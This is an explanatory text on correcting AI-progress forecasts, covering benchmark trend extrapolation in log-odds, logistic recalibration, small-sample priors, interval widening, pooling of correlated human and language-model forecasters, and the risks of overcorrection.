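A new benchmark has no trend yet, so the forecaster has to use one from an older benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is a log-odds of −3.48. If the log-odds rise as fast as FrontierMath's did in 2025, by 3.51 a year, the score will reach 51% in a year. If they rise as fast as SWE-bench Verified's, by 1.24 a year, it will reach only 10%. The starting point is also uncertain, since 3% of 68 problems is just two. Narrowing the forecast of 10% to 51% would require a reason to prefer one of the older benchmarks as a guide.

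### Recalibrating probabilities

A forecaster whose probabilities have been too low or too high can correct them with a formula:

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*)

Here *p* is the original probability, *p*′ is the corrected one, and "logit" is another name for the log-odds. The number *a* moves every forecast up or down. A value of *b* below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%, which suits an overconfident forecaster, while a value above 1 pushes them away from 50%, which suits an overly cautious one. When *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, *p*′ equals *p*.

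To find *a* and *b*, we take old forecasts with known outcomes and look for the values that would have made those outcomes most likely. We take the logarithm of *p*′ for each event that happened and of 1 − *p*′ for each one that didn't. A computer then finds the *a* and *b* that maximize the sum of these logarithms. Statisticians call this logistic regression.

Suppose a forecaster gave 100 events a 10% chance, and 20 of them happened. The same forecaster gave 100 other events a 60% chance, and 70 happened. With only two groups, the best formula fits both exactly:

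*b* = (logit 0.7 − logit 0.2) / (logit 0.6 − logit 0.1) ≈ 2.23 / 2.60 ≈ 0.86

*a* = logit 0.7 − 0.86 × logit 0.6 ≈ 0.50

A new forecast of 30% has a log-odds of −0.85. The corrected log-odds is 0.50 − 0.86 × 0.85 ≈ −0.23, or about 44%.

#### Why four questions are too few

The method fails when there is very little data. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, and all four happened. The formula would fit these outcomes best by raising every forecast to 100%, so the estimate of *a* would grow without limit. A forecaster who used the result would give every future AI breakthrough a probability of 100%.

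Part of the trouble is that we picked only outcomes that happened, so all four count as "yes". The superforecasters also gave probabilities for scores that no model achieved, and a fair fit would include those as "no".

Another remedy is to assume in advance that *a* is probably close to 0, and adjust it only gradually as outcomes come in. Suppose we keep *b* at 1 and describe our first guess about *a* with a bell curve centered on 0. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.5, the four outcomes give *a* ≈ 0.8, which turns a forecast of 10% into 20%. If the standard deviation is 1, they give *a* ≈ 2.2, which turns 10% into 51%. So with four outcomes, the correction depends mostly on the standard deviation we chose beforehand.

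For forecasts near 50% with *b* fixed at 1, the standard error of *a* is about 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of unrelated questions. With four questions, a corrected forecast of 50% could reasonably be from 12% to 88%. With a hundred, the range is 40% to 60%. Related questions add less information, and forecasts near 0% or 100% need larger samples.

Language models that make forecasts are easier to recalibrate because they can answer hundreds of old questions in a day. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three gave average probabilities 7 to 14 points above the share of events that happened. A negative *a* would correct for this. But some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, and Spiro marked 27% of the questions as likely cases. Those questions should be left out of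 the fit, because they make a model look better calibrated than it will be on new questions.

### Wider ranges and pooled forecasts

Some forecasters give a range instead of a probability. If someone's 80% ranges have contained only half of the outcomes, the ranges are too narrow. On a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side and a 50% range extends 0.67, so the ranges need to be about 1.9 times as wide (1.28 / 0.67).

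For quantities that grow by multiplying, such as revenue or time horizons, it makes sense to widen the range by ratios. For example, a forecast of 6 hours with a range of 4 to 9 spans a factor of 1.5 each way. Raising 1.5 to the power of 1.9 gives a factor of 2.16, which widens the range to about 2.8 to 13 hours. This corrects for overconfidence but leaves the central forecast at 6 hours. If most of the past misses were on the same side, the central forecast needs to move too.

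Pooling forecasts also reduces error when people make different mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that pooled forecasts in the 2022 tournament beat the typical participant by roughly one standard deviation. Pooling doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, however, and the tournament's median forecasts for AI were still too low.

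How much pooling helps depends on how closely the errors are related. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of *r*, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

times that of one forecaster. With three forecasters and unrelated errors, this is 33%. With a correlation of 0.2, within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people, it is 47%. The three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, which gives 85%, so asking all of them is little better than asking one.

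That correlation probably overstates how similar the models are, because Spiro measured each error as the probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Even two perfect forecasters who both said 50% before a coin toss would have identical errors. Still, the models had far worse Brier scores (0.161 to 0.183) than the Metaculus community (0.084), and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove their shared lean toward "yes".

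### Overcorrection

Correcting for the whole of a past error can make the next forecast worse, though a forecaster who has just been badly wrong is tempted to do it. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH the following June. The result was 50.3%, so their forecast was too low by 1.94 on the log-odds scale. Jacob Steinhardt's forecast for the year after was about 70%. Adding 1.94 to its log-odds would have raised it to 94%, much further from the actual result of 69.6%.

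A safer approach is to apply only part of the correction, and more of it as evidence builds up. One common rule multiplies the correction by

*n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of past cases. The number *k* should be large if the errors vary a lot from case to case, and small if they are consistent. Suppose three similar products had a geometric mean lead-time ratio of 1.6, and *k* is 3. The rule applies half the correction, which for a ratio means taking the square root, or about 1.26. A new five-year forecast becomes 6.3 years instead of 8.

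The right adjustment also depends on whether the forecaster has already corrected for past errors. Todd writes that by the end of 2025 he had fixed the two mistakes behind his low forecasts. A reader who raised Todd's later forecasts because his earlier ones were too low would correct for the same mistakes twice. This would further raise his revenue forecast for the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high.

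Forecasters' reasons can show what to correct. Epoch AI found two likely causes for the AI Digest forecasters being 20 points too low on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Some hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Starting the next forecast from the trend and expecting companies to publish would address these causes, and would still make sense if the next benchmark rose more slowly, whereas adding 20 points would treat the error as a fixed amount. The same forecasters were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI thinks this could just be chance and advises them not to change much because of it.

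Any correction should also beat a simple rule, such as extending the trend, on forecasts that weren't used to fit the correction. For example, a forecaster could fit it to forecasts from 2021 to 2024 and test it on those from 2025. If extending the trend does just as well, the trend is the better choice because it has fewer numbers to get wrong. This is a demanding standard, since the uncorrected forecasts of individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat the trend.

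Accuracy over a few years also isn't a good guide to who is right about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants had no distinct view of long-term risks that a reader could adopt.

Corrections based on past errors fail most badly when the conditions that produced those errors have changed. Nardo argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations when outcomes depended mostly on the technology, and that politics, the economy and relations between countries will increasingly decide them. Her examples include whether job losses will cause a populist backlash and whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. A chip shortage could slow progress on benchmarks within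 a year or two. A forecaster who had learned from 2025 and 2026 to expect scores to arrive early would then predict them too soon.
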